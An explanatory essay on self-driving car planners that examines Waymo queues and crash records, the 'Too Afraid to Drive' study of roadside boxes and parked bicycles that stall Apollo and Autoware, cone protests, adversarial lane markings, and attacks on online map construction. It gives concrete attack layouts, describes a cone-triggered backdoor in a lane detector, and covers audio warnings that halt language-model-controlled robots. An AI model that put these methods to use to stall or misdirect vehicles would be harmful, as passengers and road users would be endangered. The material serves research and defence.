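Eleven months after Ludwick's interview, a Tesla driver in San Francisco filmed a line of Waymos on Brannan Street. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, a blog post from 15 November, Herger (2026) counts 23 of them behind a van that had "apparently" parked in the second lane, and writes that the double solid line kept them from passing it.

If that is right, the cars had not learned Ludwick's lesson very well. But Herger inferred the cause. A video taken from a passing car shows where the vehicles stood, but not why the software kept them there. Web and news searches turned up no press report of the queue and no statement from Waymo, which would have the logs.

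Other explanations also fit the scene. Oncoming traffic may never have left a long enough gap. The first car may have predicted that the van was about to move, or it may have requested help from a remote assistant and been waiting for an answer. Only the first of the 23 cars was stopped behind a van. Each of the others was behind another Waymo, which looks like ordinary traffic from the back, so the 23 stopped cars should not be counted as 23 independent failures.

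Herger's post mentions a second scene in the same video, in which a faulty barrier at a railway crossing kept opening and closing. Human drivers steered around both the barrier and a Waymo waiting at it, and the Waymo eventually turned into a parking space. That is poor service for a passenger, but one would want a car to be very slow to break the rule against driving around a railway barrier.

Permission to cross the line is not always enough, as an earlier jam shows. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymos are stuck behind an Amazon van. A third, coming the other way, has stopped while apparently trying to get past the van, and a fourth is stuck behind the third. If either of the first two had pulled out, it would have met the third head-on. Human drivers sort this out with a wave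 or a flash of the headlights, or one of them reverses.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's best reply to complaints about aggressive driving is its crash record. The British consultation paper summarises a peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The study found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists. By December 2025, according to the Journal, Waymo was reporting 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

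Figures like these compare the driverless fleet's crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers, so an 85% reduction means 15 serious crashes where people driving the same distance would have had 100. A separate study used insurance claims, which do not depend on the police recording a crash. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. Waymo supplied the data for that study too.

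The comparison then depends on the estimate for human drivers. The consultation paper says a numerical target would be difficult in Britain because safety varies between types of road, good local data are scarce, and official statistics may miss some collisions. A benchmark for any city has the same problems. The paper also notes that the results come from one operator, that none of the miles counted were driven in Britain, and that the fleet did better than an average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A careful and competent driver also does better than average, so an 85% reduction doesn't by itself show that the cars meet the British standard.

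Critics have mostly attacked what the figures leave out. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises an investigation by CNN, which accepted that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but found that they also create new problems, including disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A blocked fire engine, a near miss or a queue of 23 cars does not count as a crash.

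The record has two further weaknesses as evidence about crossing double lines. The peer-reviewed miles end in January 2025, and most of the behaviour the Journal described dates from later that year, so those miles mainly cover the older, more cautious cars. A total over all miles can also hide a rare but dangerous manoeuvre. If, to use invented numbers, a car spent one mile in a thousand on the wrong side of a line, and those miles were ten times as dangerous as the rest, the overall crash rate would rise by less than 1%, too little to notice in a figure like 85% or 91%. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often its cars cross solid lines and what happens when they do.

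The figures are still strong evidence that riding in a Waymo is safer than riding with an average driver, and the reports of U-turns and tunnel lane changes are nowhere near enough to refute that. But the figures don't show whether the cars cross lines at the right moments.

### What the car must know before it crosses

A driver first has to determine whether the truck is parked or waiting in traffic. The British text, read literally, would also cover a truck at the back of a queue for a red light, because that truck is stationary too. Only the words "safe" and "necessary" would keep the driver from passing it, whereas the Spanish article excluded it outright. A human driver looks for hazard lights, an open rear door, an empty cab, or clear road in front of the truck. A truck that hasn't moved through a full cycle of the traffic lights is also probably not waiting for them.

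A car that mistakes a parked truck for a queue loses a few minutes. The opposite mistake is much worse, because the car pulls out and finds a solid row of vehicles on its right, with no gap to return to. Some stopped vehicles must not be passed at all. According to MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood*, the authorities in Austin reported 19 incidents of Waymos passing a school bus that had stopped to let children off, and a federal investigation followed. It is unclear whether the more assertive software was to blame, but a planner that has learned to go around large stationary vehicles must be able to identify buses very reliably.

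The car also needs to see far enough past the truck, and the truck is in the way. Take a lane 3.5 metres wide, with the car in the middle of it and a sensor in the centre of its roof, and suppose the truck sticks out one metre further to the left than the sensor. The sensor's line of sight past the truck's rear corner then reaches the middle of the oncoming lane at a distance of

3.5 × d,

where d is the distance from the sensor to the back of the truck. From 6 metres behind, the car sees 21 metres of the oncoming lane, and from 20 metres behind it sees 70. (Sensors on the front corners of the car see somewhat more.) This is why the Highway Code, in *Using the road 159 to 203*, warns drivers that getting too close to a large vehicle will obscure their view of the road ahead. A car that pulls up tight behind the truck, as cars in a queue do, has thrown away most of its view.

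The car could get the view back by edging one metre to the left, which is enough to see straight down the side of the truck. But a car 2.11 metres wide, the width in the Apollo code from the first section, has only about 70 centimetres to spare on each side, so moving one metre puts it 30 centimetres over the line. Human drivers do this all the time, but a car with a hard constraint can't, so it can't see whether crossing would be safe. An exception that applies only once the road is known to be clear has the same defect, unless it also lets the car edge out slowly to look.

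Last comes the time spent facing oncoming traffic. If the car covers a distance s on the wrong side at speed v, it is exposed for s/v seconds, and a vehicle coming the other way at speed u covers u × s/v metres in that time. To finish before they meet, the car needs a clear view of at least

s + u × s/v.

For a truck 8 metres long, a car 5 metres long, and 12 metres in total for pulling out and back in, the passing distance s is 25 metres. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h), the pass takes 5 seconds. If oncoming traffic moves at 13 metres per second (47 km/h), the car needs 90 metres of clear road, plus a margin. Doubling the car's speed cuts that to about 58 metres, but the car is then travelling at 36 km/h past a truck, and a delivery driver may step out from behind the truck.

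The same calculation probably explains the odd-looking British limit of 10 mph for cyclists, horses and maintenance vehicles. A driver can pass something slow in seconds, but passing a car nearly as fast as their own takes far longer, so they need to see much farther ahead.

Suppose each of the 23 Waymos queued on Brannan Street took up 7 metres, including the gap in front of it. The 22 cars between the last one and the van would then fill 154 metres, with nowhere to pull in along the way. For that last car, s is 179 metres, the pass takes 36 seconds, and it needs a clear view of about 640 metres. No careful driver would try that on a city street. Only the first car had a real decision to make, and the longer it waited, the more reason every car behind it had to stay put.

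## Roadside boxes, parked bikes and traffic cones that make a car stop

*Too Afraid to Drive*, a 2022 study by Wan and colleagues, showed that two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane could make some planning software stop a car and keep it there. Unlike the delivery truck, the boxes were not in the car's way. The study, which is also the source of the Apollo code in the first section, was the first systematic search for ways to exploit a cautious planner with ordinary objects.

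A passenger in a driverless Waymo filmed one of the incidents that prompted the work by Wan and colleagues. The car got stuck at traffic cones that did not block its way. It requested help from remote staff twice, which made things worse, and the trip ended more than ten minutes late after a road crew came out. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect that the planner was at fault, although Waymo published no explanation.

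### Denial of service by cardboard box

A denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until nobody else can use it, without the attacker having to break in. Wan and colleagues apply the idea to self-driving cars. In what they call semantic denial of service, a harmless scene makes a working car stop, or give up a turn or lane change that its route needs. The word "semantic" distinguishes this from a software crash or hang, because the program keeps running and only its driving decision is wrong.

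The study limits the attacker to leaving boxes or bicycles at the roadside, standing on the pavement, or driving a car legally. The attacker may not put a box in the lane, because any car should stop for that, and may not interfere with the software or the sensors. This rules out attacks that deceive perception, such as the altered images that *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) used to shift a learned planner's path. Finding a weakness requires access to the source code, but exploiting it requires no technical skill.

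The same objects can also end up at the roadside by accident. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, said in a statement from UC Irvine (2022) that the cars can't tell whether the objects were left there by accident or on purpose. An attacker, however, can choose the time and place. They could pick a motorway exit ramp, where a sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision, or the road in front of a fire station.

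### A test for too much caution

A test program can easily detect a collision. Excessive caution is harder to detect, because a car that stops may have a good reason. Wan and colleagues deal with this through what they call a planning invariant, which names a driving situation, sets conditions on everything around the car, and states what the planner must do if those conditions hold. On a single-lane road, the planner must keep driving if

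- every stationary object lies wholly outside the lane,
- every other vehicle is following behind or keeping to another lane, and
- every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards it.

Every corner of a stationary object must lie outside the lane, meaning |l| > w/2, where w is the width of the lane and l is the sideways distance from the lane's centre line to the corner. The researchers wrote invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking, and based them on norms from sources such as a driver's handbook.

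This avoids the difficulty of testing a liveness property, because "never decide to stop while the way is clear" is a safety property, which a single decision by the planner can violate.

The search tool, PlanFuzz, starts from a moment in a simulated drive when the planner correctly decides to go. It adds objects at random and moves any that break the conditions, so a box that lands in the lane is moved back to the roadside. Then it runs the planner again. If the planner stops, the tool has found a flaw. Otherwise, the tool keeps the most promising layouts, alters and recombines them, and repeats the test.

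The search treats a layout as promising if it came close to triggering a stop. For example, gaps of 2.6 and 2.2 metres both pass Apollo's width check, but the search continues from the 2.2-metre gap because it is only 9 centimetres wider than the car. An engineer first has to mark where in the code the planner commits to stopping, which took one of the researchers less than an hour.

Starting from scenes that had already led to a flaw, PlanFuzz's guided search took 46 seconds on average to find the flaw again. Random placement took 208 seconds, and a general-purpose testing tool found nothing in 24 hours. PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position and size of each object, so errors in perception cannot explain the results.

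Wan and colleagues tested the planners from Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and one from an older release of Autoware, another open-source driving system. They found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Situation | Software | What the attacker adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Boxes beside a narrow lane | Permanent stop |
| Changing lane | Apollo | A car following close behind | No lane change |
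| Going around a blocking vehicle | Apollo | An object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Going around a blocking vehicle | Apollo | Boxes off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian walking away | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Two parked bicycles | Permanent stop |
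| Following a lane | Autoware | Boxes well outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Two cars in the neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

Eight of the nine flaws can keep the car from reaching its destination, all except the emergency stop in Autoware. Eight also result from deliberately cautious design. The exception here is the flaw in which boxes off the road stop Apollo from going around a vehicle, which is probably a coding error. When the software calculates how much of its view each obstacle blocks, it carries values over from one obstacle to the next, so it can treat two small boxes on opposite sides of the road as one very wide box. A patch would fix that. The other eight are harder to fix because the code does what its writers intended.

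The researchers report no false positives, meaning that every case broke an invariant, but the invariants themselves are debatable. Many drivers would slow down or stop for a person standing still beside a crossing, even if that person was off the road. Apollo's mistake is to keep waiting for as long as the person stands there.

### How an empty lane counts as blocked

In the first section, Apollo's width check blocked a lane that had a van in it. It can also block a lane with nothing in it. Take a narrow city lane 2.7 metres wide, with a box standing just outside each edge. Apollo subtracts its 0.4-metre safety buffer on both sides, which leaves

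2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

The car is 2.11 metres wide, so the code marks the lane as blocked, although the car would fit between the boxes with 59 centimetres to spare. On a single-lane road, the car stops and stays there.

One box isn't enough to stop the car, because it leaves 2.3 metres. With two, the attacker doesn't have to place them exactly. If both stand 10 centimetres back from the lane, the remaining width is 2.1 metres, which is still a centimetre too narrow. The boxes also don't have to face each other. In the latest version Wan and colleagues looked at, they could be up to 5 metres apart along the road, which makes them look more like ordinary rubbish.

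With the same buffers and car width, Apollo can drive through a lane 3.5 metres wide, since 2.7 metres remain after the buffers are subtracted. The trap works on Apollo only if the space between the boxes is less than 2.91 metres, the width of the car plus the two buffers, so this particular flaw is confined to narrow streets.

Autoware's planner was much more cautious, keeping 1.2 metres between the side of the car and any obstacle. Wan and colleagues calculate that this made lanes up to 4.35 metres wide vulnerable. By that figure, the boxes could stand about 40 centimetres outside each edge of a 3.5-metre lane and still stop the car. In a simulation of the whole driving system, the car started braking as soon as it detected the boxes and stopped about 10 metres short of them. It was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved.

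They then tried the Autoware case with a real car, a Lincoln fitted with a lidar. In a car park, they marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the car along the lane while the lidar recorded, and the researchers later ran the recording through Autoware's object detection and planner. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

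This shows that the flaw persists with noisy real sensor data, which a simulation alone can't show. But all the permanent stops happened in simulation, because the planner never controlled a real car. UC Irvine's press statement blurs this distinction by saying that the team set up a course to "test the reactions of driverless cars".

The study also did not test any company's robotaxi. Baidu develops Apollo and runs a taxi service, but the software in its commercial cars may differ from the public code. The researchers base their claim that commercial planners share the weakness on a plausible argument about incentives and a few videos, such as the one of the Waymo at the cones.

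### Two bicycles, a tailgater and a false queue

At an American four-way stop, whoever arrives first goes first. Apollo follows this rule by keeping a list of the vehicles and bicycles that reached the junction before it and waiting until all of them have left. The code decides whether a bicycle belongs on the list by checking for a lane within 5 metres of it, which is more than the width of a motorway lane. It doesn't check whether anyone is riding the bicycle. A bicycle parked on the pavement can therefore go onto the list and never come off.

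Apollo's developers had anticipated this kind of problem and added a time limit, after which the car goes anyway. But the limit applies only when a single vehicle or bicycle is left on the list, so a second parked bicycle prevents it from applying. In simulation, two parked bicycles kept the car waiting at an otherwise empty junction.

The lane-change flaw needs a driver. Before Apollo changes lane, it checks for vehicles near the lane it wants to enter, and it counts any vehicle whose nearest side is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. Suppose both lanes are 3.55 metres wide and a car 2.11 metres wide follows in the middle of Apollo's own lane. The distance from its nearest side to the centre of the other lane is

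3.55 − 2.11/2 = 2.495 metres,

half a centimetre inside the limit. Apollo treats the following car as if it occupied the other lane and stays where it is. In wider lanes, the attacker only has to drift slightly towards that side, by 5 centimetres if the lane is 3.6 metres wide, and remains far from the line. The simulated car missed its turn. It could plan a new route, but the attacker could follow it there too, at up to 8 metres behind, and nothing about their driving would look strange except perhaps the short gap.

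A planner has to distinguish a truck double-parked to unload from one waiting in traffic. Apollo checks whether something stationary is in front of the truck. If so, it treats the truck as part of a queue and waits behind it, which is often correct. An attacker can exploit this by parking a van so that it slightly overhangs the edge of the road and putting a box in front of the overhanging part, entirely off the road. Apollo's car then waits for the van to move because it treats the van as queued behind the box.

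An attacker may not be necessary. Two delivery trucks unloading one behind the other would presumably have the same effect, and that must happen somewhere in San Francisco every day.

### Why smaller buffers are no simple cure

Reducing the numbers would prevent some needless stops, but it would probably also lead to more scraped wing mirrors or more serious collisions. If Apollo's buffer were 0.25 metres, the 2.7-metre lane would be wide enough, with 9 centimetres to spare. The developers chose 0.4 metres because the buffer has to cover errors in measuring where the box is, errors in steering, and small movements of the box itself. Wan and colleagues point out that the existing values may already be carefully tuned, so reducing them could cause collisions.

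They suggest making the margin depend on speed, because a slower car needs less room. To see what that would do, let the required margin on each side, in metres, be

m = 0.1 + 0.03v,

where v is the speed in metres per second. (The numbers are invented.) At 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, the car needs the same 0.4 metres as before. Between the two boxes it has 29.5 centimetres on each side, so it can pass at 6.5 metres per second, about 23 km/h. The boxes now cost the passenger a second or two. To stop the car completely, the attacker would have to narrow the gap to less than 2.31 metres, which in a 2.7-metre lane means putting the boxes in the road, where they no longer look harmless.

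The planner has to apply the formula to the speed at which the car could pass. If it uses the current speed, the car brakes to 23 km/h, at which the lane counts as open, then speeds up until the lane counts as blocked again. A larger problem is that some risks hardly shrink as the car slows. If perception can misplace an object by 20 centimetres, a 10-centimetre margin is too small even at walking pace. The right margin also depends on the type of object, since a parked car needs more room than a cardboard box because someone may open its door. Wan and colleagues left the design of such a rule to future work.

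They also suggest detecting the attack itself, for example by recognising suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. This seems less promising, because knowing the motive might help the police but hardly changes what the planner should do. The car should drive on if the lane is clear and stop if it isn't, whether someone put the boxes there on purpose or they fell off a lorry.

### What has changed since 2022

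All the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were also in version 6.0, the latest when the study came out. Neither project appears to have announced a fix since, so evidence of whether the flaws were fixed has to come from later code and documents.

The current Autoware is different software with a more flexible design. According to Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects*, it divides the space beside an obstacle into a hard margin, which the self-driving car always keeps, and a soft margin, which it gives up when the road is narrow. If the obstacle is a car, the soft margin is 0.3 metres and the hard margin is 0.2 metres. The hard margin increases to 0.7 metres if that car is parked, because its doors may open and people may get out. The planner can also use the oncoming lane if the operator allows it.

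Autoware has adopted speed-dependent passing as well. A separate module slows the car according to its sideways distance d from an obstacle. Between a smallest distance d₁ and a largest distance d₂, the permitted speed rises in a straight line from v₁ to v₂:

v = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) · (d − d₁)/(d₂ − d₁).

This is close to the repair that Wan and colleagues proposed, and the software is in active use. Clement's *Motion Velocity Planner*, the page for the surrounding planner, gives 20 November 2026 as the date of the latest update.

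The new margins are closer to the old ones than they look, because the software first draws a box around each vehicle with an extra 0.5 metres on every side and measures the margins from there. *fix(avoidance): tune lateral margin params*, by the developer satoshi-ota (March 2024), reports tuning these values on public roads and gives the resulting minimum distance from a parked vehicle as 1.2 metres, exactly the buffer in the old planner. If less room is available, the car stops until the system, or a human operator in manual mode, approves a path around the vehicle.

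If no path keeps the hard margin, this module does nothing and leaves the obstacle to another module. According to Autoware, that module stops the car for stationary obstacles within a set distance of its path. A user of the newer software filed a bug report with Autoware about a case similar to the two boxes. Two vehicles stand on either side of a simulated lane, and one reaches into it. The planner steers between them but comes too close to one, and the stopping module halts the car. Unlike with the boxes, one vehicle is in the way, but the case shows that two modules with separate margins can still give conflicting results about whether a gap is wide enough.

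There is less evidence for Apollo. *planning模块(11)*, a programmer's walkthrough of newer Apollo code from December 2025, describes a function that cuts off the planned path at the first point where the remaining width is too small for the car. The newer code therefore keeps the basic check, but the walkthrough doesn't establish whether it keeps the 0.4-metre buffer.

Baidu has considered alternatives. A patent application from Baidu USA (2022) describes setting the space for passing an obstacle according to the lane's layout and the car's speed and width. *Parallel obstacle buffer system for path planning* (Zhu, 2023), a patent Baidu filed in May 2020, well before *Too Afraid to Drive* appeared, covers planning with a range of buffers, from a minimum to a maximum, instead of a single one. Neither filing shows that any car uses the method it describes.

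Autoware has changed its design in the direction the study recommended, and a car running it should get past many obstacles that would have stopped one running the old version. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 tests on the current version of either system, so it is unclear how many of the nine flaws are gone.

### Would a learned planner stop for the boxes?

A learned planner has no hard-coded rule that subtracts 0.4 metres. Its training data probably includes thousands of drivers passing bins and parked bicycles without stopping, so it is reasonable to expect the planner to do the same. This is largely untested, and most later research looks for planners that are too bold.

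*Natural Adversaries* (2024) follows up on PlanFuzz by testing cars with realistically placed roadside objects. *SafePlanner* (2026) found 520 hazardous behaviours in planning software and traced them to 15 root causes. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (November 2026) tested two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner. In one set of scenarios, the planner had to respond to a hostile vehicle braking. Flow Planner failed in 58% of these cases and Diffusion Planner in 15%, and every failure was a collision that was the planner's fault.

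These planners braked too little, the opposite of the 2022 problem. But the test counted collisions as failures, so it could not detect needless stops or show whether boxes would make these planners stop too.

*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is more informative because it scores progress as well as safety, each from 0 to 1. In scenes prone to collisions, Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scored 0.94 for progress and 0.43 for safety, while PDM Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 0.86 and 0.77. Three other learned planners also made more progress than PDM Closed but drove less safely. Only one learned planner, GC-PGP, made less progress, scoring 0.60.

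The same study also measured the downside of caution. In scenes that require some understanding of the situation, it had a language model advise a simple rule-based planner. When the researchers told this combination to prioritize stopping, its penalty score for general scenes fell from 0.56 to 0.15, but its progress also fell, from 0.60 to 0.40. The overall score, which combines the two, got worse.

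Systems that learn their behaviour can have the same weakness as those that follow hand-written rules. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes an attack on robots controlled by a language model. The attacker plays a short safety warning, such as "stop immediately", into the robot's audio channel. The model tends to follow the warning even when there is no hazard, and the robot halts. Defences that prevented the outright stop often led to other delays, with the robot repeatedly acknowledging the alert or just waiting. The robots halt because the model has learned to act on warnings, which is normally desirable, rather than because someone wrote a rule with a bad number in it.

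Running PlanFuzz on a learned driving planner looks feasible. Its invariants, such as "keep driving if the lane is clear", apply however the planner works. Only the measure of how close the code came to stopping would need replacing. Wan and colleagues suggest using the network's gradient instead, which shows how small changes in the scene would change the network's output. Web searches found no published attempt.

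### Cones on bonnets

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel stopped commercial robotaxis with a cruder method. The group, which campaigns against the dominance of cars, put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise, then a rival owned by General Motors. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a TikTok video in which the group demonstrated the trick. At the time, a state commission was about to vote on letting both companies expand and charge fares throughout the city.

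Mission Local (2023) sent a reporter out with four of the protesters, who rode bicycles with cones in the baskets. They stopped three cars that evening, and had stopped about ten on their best night that week. The group had rules: no cars with passengers, no cars at bus stops or in the middle of a junction, and no cones taken from real hazards. They broke the first rule at least once, when tinted windows hid a woman inside a Waymo, who shouted at them.

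The protesters had found the method by chance, according to an account quoted in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023). A few of them saw a stationary robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet and weren't sure whether the cone had stopped the car or someone had put it there to mark a breakdown, so they tested it.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why the cones stopped the cars. The group suspected that the cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. A third possibility is that the software stops for any unexplained object on the car. A cardboard box of the same size would also work under the first and third explanations, but not the second. Waymo said the group's "understanding of how AVs operate" was incorrect, but the statement reported in The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise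 and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* doesn't give a correct explanation.

Whatever the mechanism, a car that stops with a cone on its bonnet has arguably done the right thing, as a human driver would stop too, whereas a planner that stops for two boxes outside the lane has misjudged the road. Brad Templeton, commenting on Schneier's post, called the behaviour a feature, because the companies had designed early robotaxis to stop whenever anything was wrong. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, replied that it was still a security problem, because a human driver can get out and remove the cone and the car cannot. Both seem right, since stopping is sensible but a car with nobody inside has no way to end the stop. The imagined ring of cones around a Tesla would trap the car in the same way without touching it.

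KION reported that the coned cars stayed put until a technician came to reset them, and the protesters told Mission Local that company teams could arrive within ten minutes. If they always came that quickly, coning ten cars in a night would take away less than two hours of service in total. The economic damage was tiny, and the group gained far more from the publicity. One of its posts had about 4.6 million views within days.

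That fits one of the motives Wan and colleagues had listed a year earlier. They expected some attacks to be political, like some attacks on websites, and others to come from companies that wanted to make a rival look unreliable. Safe Street Rebel complained that the cars block buses and emergency vehicles, add to traffic and are "a surveillance nightmare" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Its protest also made the cars block the street, but an organiser told KQED that the group didn't really need cones to show how vulnerable the cars were.

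Robbery is a more worrying motive. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that a thief could stop a robotaxi with a rubbish bin and rob the passenger, whereas a human driver might swerve around the bin or reverse. Another replied that the car would film the thief and call the police. That might deter some thieves, but it would not help the passenger much before the police arrived.

Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would report interference with its cars to the police. Cruise said that obstructing its vehicles risked causing congestion. When Mission Local published its report, the police had not told it whether putting a cone on a car was a crime. The city's transport agency, which had itself complained about stalled robotaxis, declined to endorse anything that might increase their number and repeated its concerns about the ones already stalling.

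The protest didn't stop the expansion. By February 2024, Fortune was reporting that Waymo was growing in Los Angeles and Austin, and that a crowd in San Francisco had destroyed one of its cars, a much more serious attack than disabling a car with a cone.

It is unknown whether a cone still stops a robotaxi. Web searches found no report of it happening in 2025 or 2026, and no announcement from Waymo that it had changed the behaviour. Waymo has a good reason to keep it. In October 2023, officials suspended Cruise's licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and few engineers would now want to teach a car to keep moving with an unexplained object against its body. Shortening the wait would be safer than letting the car drive on. If the remote staff can see the cone through the car's cameras, they could use the loudspeaker to ask a passer-by to remove it.

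## False lane markings and the limits of learned perception

In the case of the two cardboard boxes, perception was right and the planner was wrong. But a planner can also apply a sensible rule, such as "stay between the lines", when perception has detected a line that isn't there or missed one that is. A hard constraint doesn't protect against these errors and can even do harm, because a planner that may never cross a line will follow a false one wherever it leads.

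### From stickers to shadows

In 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* (Schneier, 2019) quotes the lab's summary, which describes the stickers as "minor changes on the road". The lab also fooled the automatic windscreen wipers, which, like lane recognition, relied purely on camera data. The summary does not give the number of trials. The software it names, version 18.6.1, is more than seven years old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

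Schneier wrote that the researchers had made the car drive into oncoming traffic. One reader replied that they had only shown it entering the wrong lane, and that another part of the software should still prevent a collision. The distinction is fair, but once the car is in the wrong lane, only collision avoidance and an attentive driver protect against a head-on crash.

In 2021, Takami Sato and colleagues attacked lane centring, the driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane, with a road patch designed to look like dirt. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the detected lane shifting to the left and the car steering left to follow it. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), the car can leave its lane within a driver's reaction time, so a supervising driver may react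 too late.

Shadows can cause similar errors without an attacker. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven lane detectors on simulated roads with 14 kinds of natural illusion, such as shadows, reflections and road damage. The illusions reduced the share of lane points that a detector placed within 20 pixels of their true position by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Shadows caused the largest average drop (7.2 points) and road damage the smallest (2.6). The drop ranged from 2.5 points for the mildest illusions to 19 for the most severe.

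A detector that does well on clean images can still lose a lot of accuracy when illusions are added. GANet, one of the more accurate detectors, lost the most, 7.5 points, while SCNN, the least accurate, lost only 4.1. GANet still did better with the illusions than SCNN did without them. The researchers also tested four driving models that combine vision and language. Obstructions on the road hurt these models most and shadows hardly affected them, so the lane detector results did not predict which illusions would affect them most.

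All of this took place in simulation, including drives with the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot in which wrong decisions led to accidents. Training on difficult examples recovered an average of 4.2 points for two of the detectors.

Someone who can tamper with the training data can also train the detector to make a hidden error. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), an ordinary traffic cone triggered such an error in 57 of 100 photographs from four closed roads. The test scored the detected lanes but did not use them to steer a car. Inspecting the road would not reveal this attack, because the cone is real and the fault is in the network.

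### A lane map drawn on the move

Stored maps are expensive to make and soon go out of date, so some companies have the car make its own. In online map construction, a neural network turns images from cameras all around the car into a map of the road ahead, including its edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. The planner then uses this map as it would a stored one.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that networks that map the road as a car drives tend to draw roads as symmetrical. At a fork, for example, the left edge of the road may run straight on while the right edge curves away into a side road. The network often draws the right edge as a mirror image of the left, which leaves the side road off the map.

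This happens without any interference. The researchers took 100 frames of asymmetrical roads from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. MapTR, a widely used network, drew about a third of them as symmetrical (the paper gives both 31 and 35). VectorMapNet, a less advanced network, drew 60 as symmetrical. The reverse mistake was rarer. MapTR made it on 19 of 100 symmetrical roads, and VectorMapNet on 7.

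Lou and colleagues give three causes. Only about a quarter of the training frames show asymmetrical roads. The network also lets the lines influence one another as it draws them, so a straight edge on one side makes it draw the other side straighter. Finally, it represents each line as a string of freely movable points, which makes a curve easy to flatten.

The network is also more confident when it makes this mistake. The researchers measured confidence by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its answers varied. The uncertainty score was 0.18 when it wrongly drew an asymmetrical road as symmetrical, but 0.46 when it drew a road as asymmetrical. A car programmed to slow down when perception is uncertain would therefore not slow down when the network makes this mistake.

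An attacker can exploit the bias by hiding the part of the scene that shows the turn, which makes the network rely more on the opposite edge. Lou and colleagues did this from the roadside with either a bright light that dazzles the cameras or a printed board. They aimed either to make a turn vanish from the map or to make it appear too early.

| Test | What counts as a failure | No attack | Light | Board |
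|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn hidden, 100 recorded frames | Planner finds no path to at least one goal | 27 | 44 | 44 |
| Turn too early, 100 recorded frames | A planned path crosses the real road edge | 10 | 27 | 21 |
| Turn hidden, 8 real scenes | Map shows a straight road | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Turn too early, 8 real scenes | Map shows the turn too early | 0 | 3 | 2 |

For the recorded frames, the researchers added the light or board digitally, and a conventional planner worked out paths from MapTR's map. For the real scenes, a team member drove a test car with six cameras past a real light or board on closed roads in an industrial park, and the researchers scored the map for one moment in each scene. The study found wrong maps in the real scenes and wrong planned paths in the recorded frames. The planner never steered the car, so the study did not show a car turning into a kerb.

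Hiding a turn was much easier than moving one. The early-turn attack depends on road edges beyond the turn, which are farther away and harder for the cameras to see. For the light, knowing about the bias mattered less than one might expect. A search for a position that ignored the bias but used the same number of tries still raised unsafe plans from 10 to 21 or 22 frames in 100, compared with 27 for the full method. That difference of five or six frames could partly be chance.

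In a few extra tests, the light hid the turn under cloud and at night, but the board failed in the dark. The effect fades once the car has passed. In a more worrying incident, a passing vehicle briefly blocked the view of the turn, and the network drew a straight road even without the light.

As a defence, Lou and colleagues gave MapTR ten more rounds of training on 2,471 asymmetrical frames. The number of frames with an unreachable goal fell from 44 to 33 with the light and from 44 to 41 with the board. Unsafe plans fell from 26 to 21 with the light but rose from 17 to 18 with the board. The starting figures for unsafe plans differ slightly from the table because they come from a separate run. The extra training therefore helps against dazzling light but does little against a board whose pattern an attacker has tuned to the network. Even with the light, the retrained network had more frames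 with an unreachable goal (33) than the original network had without an attack (27).

### How an error becomes a stop, a swerve or nothing

A wrong map or a false object doesn't always change what the car does. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. It traces each attack from the sensor through perception, tracking and prediction to the planner, and notes what must be true at each step for the error to get through.

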